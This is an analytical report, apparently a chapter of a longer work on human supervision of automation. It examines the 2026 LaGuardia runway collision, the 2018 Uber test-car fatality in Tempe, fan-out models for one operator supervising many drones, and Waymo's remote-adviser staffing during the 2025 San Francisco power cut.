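On 22 March 2026, New York's LaGuardia Airport had the required two controllers in its tower. At 23:37 a landing Air Canada Express jet from Montreal hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital, six with serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). The board marks its information as preliminary and has not determined a cause. It does not appear to have published a final report by early December 2026.

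Late flights had made the night busier than planned. WTOP's *Key takeaways from a report into the deadly plane crash at LaGuardia* (2026) cites data showing arrivals and departures after 22:00 were more than double the number scheduled. A dozen flights landed between 23:00 and the collision, or about one every three minutes. Then a United Airlines jet that had twice abandoned its take-off declared an emergency because of a smell that was making flight attendants ill.

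The more senior controller, who was in charge of the shift and normally handled ground traffic, began coordinating the emergency response. The other took over the ground radio while continuing to direct landings and take-offs. They therefore combined the positions in response to a sudden surge in work. Remote staff face the same problem when several vehicles need help at once.

CNN's *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision* describes what followed. At 23:35:07 the controller cleared the Air Canada jet to land. Twenty-one seconds later, a convoy of fire trucks set out for the United jet on the other side of the airport. At 23:37:04, almost two minutes after the landing clearance, the same controller told the trucks to cross the runway the Air Canada jet was approaching. The Air Canada jet was then about 130 feet above the ground.

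The accounts differ slightly on the timing. CBS News' *Firefighter in deadly LaGuardia Airport runway crash heard "stop" message* puts both the trucks' request and the permission to cross at 23:36:55. The later time for the permission better fits the earlier statement, reported by AP, that it came 12 seconds before the jet touched down. Either way, the controller soon noticed the mistake and was telling the trucks to stop by about 23:37:12. A firefighter in the leading truck heard this but did not realise whom it was for until a later call named the truck, which was by then on the runway.

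At 23:35:47 one of the emergency vehicles tried to call the tower, but another transmission obscured the message, much as a transmission from the Airbus had blocked the Boeing's report to Zurich. The tower didn't ask which vehicle needed to cross until nearly a minute later. If they had spoken earlier, the crossing might have happened well before the jet arrived, though the available timeline can't show whether the controller would have allowed it.

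The controller, who had about 18 years' experience, had been on duty for less than an hour, so a long watch is unlikely to explain the clearance. Sleep-related fatigue is still possible, but the investigators have published no finding of it. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, warned against blaming distraction and described a heavy workload. The facts so far support her, but they don't show exactly why the controller gave the clearance. The timeline would look the same if the controller had forgotten the jet, expected the trucks to cross sooner or confused one runway with another.

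### Why no alarm sounded

LaGuardia's ASDE-X system combines radar with signals from transponders, devices that broadcast an aircraft's or vehicle's identity and position. It shows controllers what is on the runways and sounds an alarm if it predicts a collision. The fire trucks had no transponders. With radar alone, the system could not reliably tell the seven vehicles in the convoy apart, and their symbols on the display kept merging. ASDE-X did not predict a collision, so no alarm sounded.

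The FAA had recommended transponders for such vehicles in May 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*. Technicians at Zurich had switched the visual alert off for the night, but LaGuardia's alarm system was running normally and had the same weakness every night a convoy crossed a runway. It is also less certain that an alarm would have prevented the LaGuardia accident, because the trucks and the jet came into conflict only in the last half-minute, whereas the Zurich alert would have come minutes before the collision. Homendy said investigators needed to do more work on the question.

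Another automatic system did work. Red lights at the edge of the runway, which warn crossing traffic to stop, stayed on until about three seconds before the collision, but the truck drove through them. One former airline pilot told WTOP that the lights should have stopped the truck whatever the controller had said. A former crash investigator said they may have been hard to see on a dark night with wet pavement.

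If the firefighters did see the lights, they faced a similar choice to the Tupolev's crew, between a controller's instruction and an automatic warning. In both accidents the warning was correct and the crew followed the controller. People have good reason to trust a controller, who usually knows more than they do, but that trust means one overloaded controller's mistake can override a working safeguard.

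### The two who had left

In August 2026 the FAA determined that two other controllers had left work an hour early on the night of the LaGuardia accident, according to ABC7's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). Funk, in *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early*, reports that they could lose their jobs. NPR's *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* had not confirmed the early departures, but Tom Lintner, a former LaGuardia controller, told NPR that the practice, which controllers call an "early shove", was well known.

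This seems to conflict with the board's finding, in its preliminary report, that having two controllers on duty was consistent with the schedule. That finding most likely applied to the midnight shift, while the two controllers who left belonged to the evening shift and should have overlapped with it. If so, the tower met its overnight minimum but had fewer people than it should have had at that hour.

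Another controller could have taken over the ground radio when the emergency began. A ground controller normally has to ask the controller in charge of the runway before sending a vehicle across it, but this step disappears when one person does both jobs. With the jobs split, the second controller would have had to tell the first, who had just cleared a jet to land on that runway, that the trucks wanted to cross. The second controller would not have needed to be more vigilant than the first, or even to be looking at the jet.

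It is less clear that either of the two would have been in that position. Lintner explained that controllers generally work for no more than two hours before a break, and that when the last break falls at the end of a shift, a manager may let them go home early instead. If they had stayed, they might have spent that hour in a break room, like the second controller in Zurich. Unlike Zurich, though, LaGuardia had some warning. Traffic had been heavy since 22:00, and the emergency was under way before the trucks left their station. The controller in charge would therefore have had a reason to call a colleague back, and perhaps a few minutes to do it, but there may have been nobody to call because the evening shift had left.

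## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: one safety driver instead of two

Uber chose to remove the second person from its self-driving test cars in the autumn of 2017, whereas LaGuardia's tower may have been a controller short because two went home early. About five months later, on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The only person on board was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and the automated driving system and take over in an emergency.

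NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensors, a camera facing the safety driver, and her phone records. This evidence shows where she was looking in the minutes before the crash, which nobody could establish for the master of Solong.

### The last six seconds

At 21:58 the car, a modified Volvo SUV, was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 44 mph. It was dark, but there were street lights. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking across the road with a bicycle, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The safety driver was Rafaela Vasquez, 44.

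| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down at the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane | |
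| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay on braking begins | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

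The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and, with no history to track, treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would keep travelling along her lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it was not designed to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

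### Two braking systems that did not brake

Uber had limited its system's emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. It did not alert her when this delay began. If the car could still avoid a collision after that second, it braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, which was about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though braking hard could have reduced the force of the impact.

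The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car avoided her in 17 simulations, because slowing down gave her time to get out of its path, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

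With the Volvo system off and Uber's own braking restricted, the safety driver was the main protection against a collision. She had to notice the danger herself because the alert came too late for anyone to use. An earlier alert may have led her to expect more warning when the system failed. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging. She took control within three seconds and switched it back on ten seconds later.

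### Where the safety driver was looking

Vasquez had taken a phone out of her backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and put it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. Her account with a video service streamed a television show from 21:16 to 21:59, which covered the whole trip. KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* cites a newspaper report that the show was *The Voice*.

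The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez spent 34% of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for the car to travel about a third of a mile at 45 mph. She took it on the same section of Mill Avenue, on the previous lap of the route.

In the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one lasted about five seconds, which was not unusual for this trip.

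The safety driver told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system. The tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash.

### Fatigue or trust in the machine

NTSB found no evidence that Vasquez was fatigued. She had got home from her previous shift at 03:15 and had about seven hours to sleep. Around noon she travelled 109 miles to Tucson to see her family, and she was back at work by 19:30. She had been driving for about 45 minutes at the time of the crash.

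Like the ship's officers, the driver may have slept less than she had time for, and the trip to Tucson made her day long. But 22:00 is soon after the evening peak in alertness that the fatigue model predicts. Short sleep could have made her less attentive, but it would not explain why a television show was playing.

The vigilance decrement does not fit this case well either. Mackworth's observers missed more signals over time even though they were trying to watch. Vasquez put her phone in place before the trip began, and her longest look away came only about a quarter of an hour after she reached public roads. Boredom may have made the phone more tempting, but her inattention did not simply build up as the drive went on.

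Vasquez's long experience of the system working probably mattered more. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that she had supervised the car in autonomous mode for 152 hours and had driven this 11.2-mile route 73 times. Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. In the 1993 experiment on complacency, people missed most of a reliable machine's failures only when they had other tasks. Vasquez had few, but the television show competed for her attention in much the same way.

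The driver's behaviour fits the definition of automation complacency. Uber was testing unfinished software that it expected to make mistakes, and its safety drivers regularly encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The system therefore needed almost constant watching, yet she looked away for a third of the time. This doesn't prove that the 73 laps caused her to relax, because investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed any earlier video of her, and nobody can say whether she watched the road more closely on her first laps than on her last.

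### From two people to one

When Vasquez started work in June 2017, each test car carried two people. The one in the driver's seat, whom Uber called the pilot, watched the road and was ready to take over. The co-pilot, in the passenger seat, used a laptop to follow the car's path and record anything unusual. The co-pilot also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the operations centre. Uber trained its staff for both roles.

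In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs. It had installed a tablet that allowed the safety driver to record an event with one or two touches, and it said using one person per car let it run more cars. Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October.

The tablet made recording easier, but the safety driver now had to look away from the road to use it. The change also removed a second observer. A co-pilot might not have spotted Herzberg in time, because the co-pilot's job involved looking at a laptop. But even allowing for social loafing, a co-pilot would almost certainly have noticed the driver watching television.

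Removing the co-pilot also weakened Uber's other checks. The company banned phone use at the wheel and encouraged staff to report colleagues who broke the rules, but a safety driver working alone had no one in the car to report her. Each car had a camera facing the driver, yet supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed such recordings and found 18 safety drivers who had broken the phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Supervisors looked at so little video that the true number was probably higher. Vasquez had no disciplinary record and had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the bonus on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and had little information about how well she watched the road.

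Uber allowed safety drivers to drive for up to 10 hours in a shift, with a compulsory break after four and a half hours and a recommended one every two and a half. These limits might help with tiredness, but Vasquez was well within them. Uber also told safety drivers to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake, which would help them react faster, but only once they had noticed a problem.

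### Who or what caused the crash

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg crossing the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

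Board member Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He thought Uber, too, had become complacent, having removed the co-pilot partly because the tests were going so well.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, objects to naming Vasquez as the probable cause. He agrees with most of the board's analysis but thinks the conclusion contradicts that analysis. He argues that if people are bad at watching a reliable machine, and Uber gave someone that job with no effective safeguards, her inattention was a predictable result of Uber's decisions. Uber also had far more time and knowledge than she did to prevent the crash. Green suspects that the board reserved "probable cause" for the last event before the impact, which usually means blaming the person nearest to it. Even by that rule he finds the board inconsistent, because Herzberg's crossing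 was just as close in time but is listed only as a contributing factor, and the software's failure is not listed at all.

Uber had already caught other safety drivers using phones, so it knew that its phone ban alone did not work. This is a strong argument against treating Vasquez as the only cause. Under its rules, the board does not assign fault or blame, but many readers will not notice the difference between naming a probable cause and blaming someone.

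Vasquez was streaming a show on her phone, which Uber's rules prohibited. Drifting attention is hard to control, but streaming a show is a choice. Nobody can watch a dull road with full attention for 73 laps, but a driver can look away for much less than a third of the trip. Green reports that Vasquez said she was using Slack, a messaging app, for work, which differs from her earlier statement about the tablet. The streaming records support neither account. Green considers this question beside the point because he thinks what matters is why she felt safe looking away at all. The reason matters for preventing the next crash, but it does not remove her responsibility.

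Green also argues that "automation complacency" explains nothing, because investigators infer it from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. This is a fair criticism of definitions that refer to a state of mind, such as "self-satisfaction". It works less well here, because the camera recorded the safety driver looking away repeatedly throughout the trip, and nearly all of that evidence is independent of the crash.

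### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

Green's boldest claim is that it made no difference where Vasquez was looking, because very few people supervising such a car would have avoided hitting Herzberg. Herzberg was wearing dark clothes, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she came from the side at a place where drivers would not expect anyone.

The NTSB disagrees. It accepts that a driver might not have seen the pedestrian when the radar first detected her, because the car was still in a bend. But the road was straight from 3.9 seconds before impact, when she was entering the lane next to the car's. The board calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time, and it estimated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and react.

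The 1.9-second figure may be too short. At 44 mph the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop, and the board seems to have subtracted all of that from the time available. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop travels at half its initial speed on average. In those 2.1 seconds it covers only as much road as it would have covered in 1.05 seconds without braking:

3.9 − 1.05 = 2.85 seconds.

A driver therefore had nearly 3 seconds after the start of the straight to notice Herzberg and begin braking, minus a moment for the brakes to take full effect. Slowing without stopping might also have been enough, as it was in most of Volvo's simulations.

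It is less certain that a driver would have noticed Herzberg. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer driving the car saw a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew there was someone to look for, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but does not show that an unsuspecting driver would have seen her at once. Even so, an attentive driver would have had a good chance of preventing the crash or reducing its severity. Green is probably right that some attentive drivers would have failed, but that does not support his claim that looking away had no effect.

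### The prosecution

In March 2019 the prosecutor handling the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as Fortune (2019) reports, but recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide, which carried a sentence of up to eight years in prison, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023).

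The safety driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to ABC15.

Because the driver pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much of her behaviour was a personal failing and how much was a predictable result of the job. She alone was held criminally responsible, although the NTSB had found serious failings at Uber. Prosecuting a safety driver may discourage others from watching television at work, but it gives companies less reason to change a job that makes inattention likely.

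### How cameras monitor a driver

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that checked the safety driver's attention during the drive. Systems like this find the driver's face and estimate where the eyes or head are pointing. If the driver looks away from the road for too long, the system sounds an alarm. Some also check eye and mouth movements for signs of tiredness.

Uber's new system chimed when a safety driver had looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. A camera can check continuously without giving an attentive person anything extra to do, unlike a ship's watch alarm.

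Vasquez's record gives some idea of how much such a system could have helped. The NTSB does not give the exact time limit. If it was three seconds, the chime would have sounded about seven times in the last three minutes, and also during the final glance, about three seconds before impact. To stop in time, she would have had to look up, notice Herzberg and brake fully within about two seconds. With a five-second limit, the chime would have sounded at about the moment she looked up anyway, which was too late.

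The bigger benefit would probably have come earlier, because repeated alarms might have persuaded her to put the phone away, and a report of a 26-second look away from the road on any previous shift would have given a supervisor a reason to act. But a system that timed each glance separately would have missed 16 of her 23 glances in the last three minutes, because they were shorter than three seconds. Adding up the time spent looking away would catch this pattern better.

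Choosing the limit involves the same trade-off as setting a response criterion. A shorter limit catches more distraction but also produces more alarms when the driver checks a mirror or uses the tablet as instructed. Too many false alarms might lead drivers to ignore the system, much as the Commodore Goodwill's crew muted their radar alarm. A safety driver who faced the road while thinking about something else might never trigger the chime.

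Signs of tiredness are harder to interpret than where a driver is looking. Developers need recordings of people who are really tired, because software tested on actors pretending to be tired may fail with real drivers.

Railways are considering the same technology. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (2026) covers research by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute from 2022 to 2024. The researchers used a full-size locomotive simulator and looked for systems that could detect fatigue, distraction and inattention in train drivers and warn them. Carmakers already use such systems, but train drivers have different tasks, so those systems may need changes before they can monitor a train driver's attention.

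The researchers concluded that the technology could reduce human error with further refinement. This result is promising for locomotives but does not show that the technology prevents accidents there. A simulator is a sensible first test because researchers can create dangerous situations safely, but participants who know they are being studied may pay more attention than they would on an ordinary night shift.

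Uber's experience also can't show how much cameras improve safety, because the company made many other changes at the same time. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a maximum speed of 25 mph. It left Volvo's braking system on, stopped delaying its own emergency braking, and limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. It also put a second person back in the car, this time with an explicit duty to monitor the road as well as record events.

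### What the rules required

When the NTSB published its report in November 2019, Arizona still had no special requirements for companies that tested automated cars with a person inside. Any other company could have tested there with one safety driver and a camera that nobody checked. The board recommended that Arizona require companies to explain, before they began testing, how they would deal with inattentive safety drivers.

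Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018, partly in response to the Tempe crash. For tests above 25 mph, the state asked companies either to put a second person in the front of the car or to give a lone safety driver enhanced training. All six companies testing there in 2019 used two people. Training can improve a driver's emergency manoeuvres and knowledge of the system's weaknesses, but it is a poor substitute for a second person when the driver has stopped watching. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, including practice at spotting pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks.

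## One operator supervising many vehicles: drone experiments and robotaxi support centres

Uber went from two people in each self-driving car to one. Robotaxi companies now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and a small remote staff supports the whole fleet. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for about 3,000 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how long a car can drive without help and how long a person takes to help it.

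### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles or software agents that one person can supervise before some wait too long for attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps working acceptably after the operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again, including time spent thinking.

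Their example is a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the operator sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops. Suppose it runs for 9 minutes on average and the operator needs 1 minute to redirect it. The robot then takes up one minute in every ten:

Share of the operator's time = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time) = 1/(1 + 9) = 10%

Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the operator's whole time:

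Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 9/1 + 1 = 10

The operator helps one robot while the other nine run.

Ten is an upper limit, because the operator could reach it only with no spare time and with robots stopping exactly a minute apart. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. The operator has to choose which robot to help and work out what is happening around it before deciding what to do. Olsen and Goodrich think having to work out the situation again after each switch is probably the biggest limit on fan-out.

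Neglect time can mislead too. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next tree, so its fan-out improves although it gets less done. An operator who doesn't trust the robot will step in early, which shortens neglect time even though the robot hasn't changed.

### Adding the waits

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that a vehicle in trouble may have to wait before anyone starts to help it. The operator may be busy with another vehicle, or may not have noticed the problem. They add both waits to the interaction time:

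Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + time in the queue + time unnoticed) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 30 seconds in the queue and goes unnoticed for another 90, fan-out falls from 10 to 4:

9/(1 + 0.5 + 1.5) + 1 = 4

The formula counts waiting as if it used up the operator's time, which it doesn't, so the result is best treated as a cautious limit. Waits also depend on the number of vehicles, so those measured with four will probably be too short for ten. As a separate guide, Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. By that rule, the operator in the example should have seven robots.

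They measured the waits in an experiment with 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking ground targets, in two 30-minute sessions. Helping a drone took 82 seconds on average, and a drone in the queue waited 35 seconds. When the operator failed to notice a problem, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the total delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

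The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only while the operator was not working on anything else, so a shortage of time can't directly explain most of the delay. The operators had time to respond but didn't realise that a drone needed help.

Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67% in the harder session, depending on the software version. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but its users spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate help. In another version, which armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, the reduction was still 36%. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

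### When every vehicle stops at once

Both formulas assume that the vehicles run into trouble independently. If all ten robots stop at once, the operator still needs a minute for each, so the last one waits 9 minutes and the average wait is 4.5 minutes.

More reliable vehicles don't remove this problem. Suppose each vehicle needs one minute of help every five hours. Ten vehicles would occupy the operator about 3% of the time, and in theory one person could supervise 300. But if fog stops all ten at once, the last one still waits 9 minutes. The operator can therefore be underloaded for hours and then overloaded for minutes, which can't be seen from average workload. If the company assigns each operator more vehicles because they are more reliable, the queue after a shared failure gets longer.

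### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) studied operators supervising several unmanned vehicles when workload is low, in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Hart's *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010) describes the same experiment in more detail, with slightly different scores.

Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures left usable data for only 30, aged 19 to 32. Each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours, looking for targets, tracking them and destroying the hostile ones. A computer planned the routes and prompted the operator to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. There were only four targets, and a new one became possible to find each hour. Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission, and could use the internet, their phones,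 magazines and snacks. They knew a camera was filming them.

The mission required less than 2% of their time, or under five minutes in four hours. They worked for about 27 minutes, or 11% of the time, mostly ordering extra searches and revising plans that didn't need revision. How often the computer prompted them made no clear difference to how long they worked. Hart concludes that people crave at least a moderate workload. That is plausible, but the best performer would win a $250 gift card, so they may have done some of the extra work to win it.

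Participants gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention between it and something else for 22%, and were distracted for 44%. Full attention declined from hour to hour and levelled off in the third. Even so, Cummings and colleagues report that participants generally reacted faster to the computer's prompts as time went on, perhaps because they had had more practice.

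The winner concentrated on the screen for 75% of the time. The man in second place scored only 1% worse, although he was distracted for almost a third of the session. He spent about two hours debating politics with another participant but checked his mission about 42 times an hour. The woman he was debating, who was not among the top performers, turned to a project on her own laptop whenever he looked at his screen.

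People in the study who concentrated more tended to score higher, though the correlation was a modest 0.37 and fell just short of statistical significance. The data don't support a general rule that operators perform better with a little distraction, which is how MIT News summarised the study. A fairer conclusion is that some people can be distracted for long periods and still do well if they keep checking, though one man's success can't show how many others could do the same.

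Regular checking works only if the time between checks is shorter than the time a problem takes to become serious. A simulated vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, but the safety driver in Tempe had only seconds to react.

Performance was also uneven. Hart compared the scores with those from a busier version of the simulation, and both the best and the worst scores came from the quiet version. Five of the 30 participants destroyed no hostile targets in four hours. The experiment had no sudden surge of work, so it can't show how well a bored operator copes with one.

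### What Waymo's remote staff do

When a Waymo car's software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to remote staff, and the next available person with the right training answers. This means staff don't have to notice problems themselves. Waymo described the arrangement in a letter of 17 February 2026 to US senator Edward Markey, whose office published it with other companies' replies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

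Waymo's remote staff can check whether a car is empty or clean, tell the software how to interpret a scene, or suggest a path around an obstacle. They cannot steer, brake or accelerate, and the software can reject their suggestions. A specialised team in the US deals with collisions, police and towing. It can also prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though by February 2026 Waymo had used this only in training. Tesla's remote staff have more control and can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 mph.

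Waymo gives several reasons for using advisers instead of continuous monitors. The car has to avoid collisions itself because there is no time to consult anyone, and it keeps making its own decisions while it waits for advice. Remote driving is also much more sensitive to connection delays than giving advice is. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. Most exchanges last seconds, after which the adviser can help another car, and the software resolves most requests before anyone replies.

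Markey compared the staff to aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight throughout. Waymo rejects the comparison in *Advice, not control* (2026) because its staff do not follow any particular car.

The vigilance experiments support Waymo's choice, since nobody could usefully watch dozens of uneventful journeys. A car that requests help also removes most of the delay before an operator notices a problem, which Cummings and Mitchell found to be the longest delay. But this works only for problems that the software detects. If it misclassifies a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and no operator is watching to catch the error.

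A car's request for human help can also lead to a mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote adviser. The adviser was briefly a lone overseer, although the software can reject advice. That ability protects well against a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, but less well when the car has requested help because its software cannot confidently interpret the scene.

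### Forty-three cars per person

With 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars, there were about 43 cars per person. This is only a rough guide, because some of the cars would have been parked and staff can answer only the types of request they are certified for.

The ratio also means little without knowing how often cars ask for help. Waymo treats that as confidential, and none of the seven companies Markey questioned disclosed it. An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds and each car needs one after an hour of driving:

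60/0.5 + 1 = 121 cars per person

With 43 cars, the adviser is busy for just over a third of the time. Now suppose something happens across a city and each car needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving:

10/0.5 + 1 = 21 cars per person

The adviser can keep only 21 of the 43 cars moving, and the other 22 are waiting for an answer. At two answers a minute, each of them waits about 11 minutes, even though the requests are no harder to answer than before.

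Waymo's staff typically work nine-hour shifts, including one from 21:00 to 06:00. About half are in the Philippines, which is 15 or 16 hours ahead of California, so the company could cover American nights with staff working daytime shifts. Markey's office considers overseas staff a safety risk because the connection is slower and the staff need only a local driving licence.

Waymo encourages staff to log out and rest when they feel tired, and the system passes their work to others. Logging out is easier than leaving a ship's bridge, but it relies on staff to judge their own tiredness, which people do badly. During a surge, each person who logs out lengthens everyone else's queue. Waymo assesses staff on speed as well as accuracy, which could discourage them from checking their answers. Tesla schedules two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch, in addition to seven and a half hours at the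 desk.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to more than 137,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the software sometimes sent a confirmation request to a person before a car crossed.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also describes a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some cars waited for replies and added to the congestion.

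Fast Company later examined public records of the day. According to *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of the investigation, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. Six blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the burning substation lost several minutes clearing another out of the way.

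City officials also had trouble reaching Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent almost three hours on those calls, while calls to the emergency number rose by 40%. Mayor Daniel Lurie could not reach the company at first. When he did, he demanded that it suspend the service, and it complied. Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

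Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. According to a Stanford CIS analysis, clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat every car as a separate case. Even if an adviser gives a car the right answer, another car could still be blocking it. The fan-out formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes each intervention gets a vehicle moving again.

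### More staff or fewer questions

The 7,000 crossings suggest that many of the requests were unnecessary, though Waymo hasn't shown how many cars would have crossed safely without an answer. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since announced a software update that gives cars information about outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

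In the formula's terms, Waymo lengthened the neglect time instead of hiring enough staff for peak demand. Setting how uncertain the software must be before it requests help involves the same trade-off as setting an observer's response criterion. If slight uncertainty triggers a request, a widespread problem overwhelms the staff. Raising the threshold leaves fewer cars stuck, but people then catch fewer of the software's mistakes. The change seems reasonable for dark traffic lights, because the rule for crossing is simple and the cars had already applied it many times.

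The update deals with a cause that Waymo now knows about. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by LexisNexis, argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Hiring enough staff for an earthquake would leave most of them with almost nothing to do on other days, much like the participants in the drone experiment. Waymo can move work between its centres and call in additional staff, but that takes time. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is safe and cheap, which does not cover stopping in front of an ambulance, so cars also need a way to clear the road when staff don't respond.

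### Growth and new rules in 2026

By September 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 cars and offered rides in 14 US cities, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). If staffing had stayed at February's level, that would be about 57 cars per person. Waymo had told Markey that requests per mile were falling and that it would adjust staffing to match, so the higher ratio wouldn't necessarily mean longer waits.

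Expanding to new cities may have the opposite effect. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they have no script for. Missy Cummings, who ran the drone experiments, estimates that such holdups take about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo. That is compatible with Waymo's average reply time of seconds, because a few badly stuck cars would have little effect on an average that includes thousands of easy questions.

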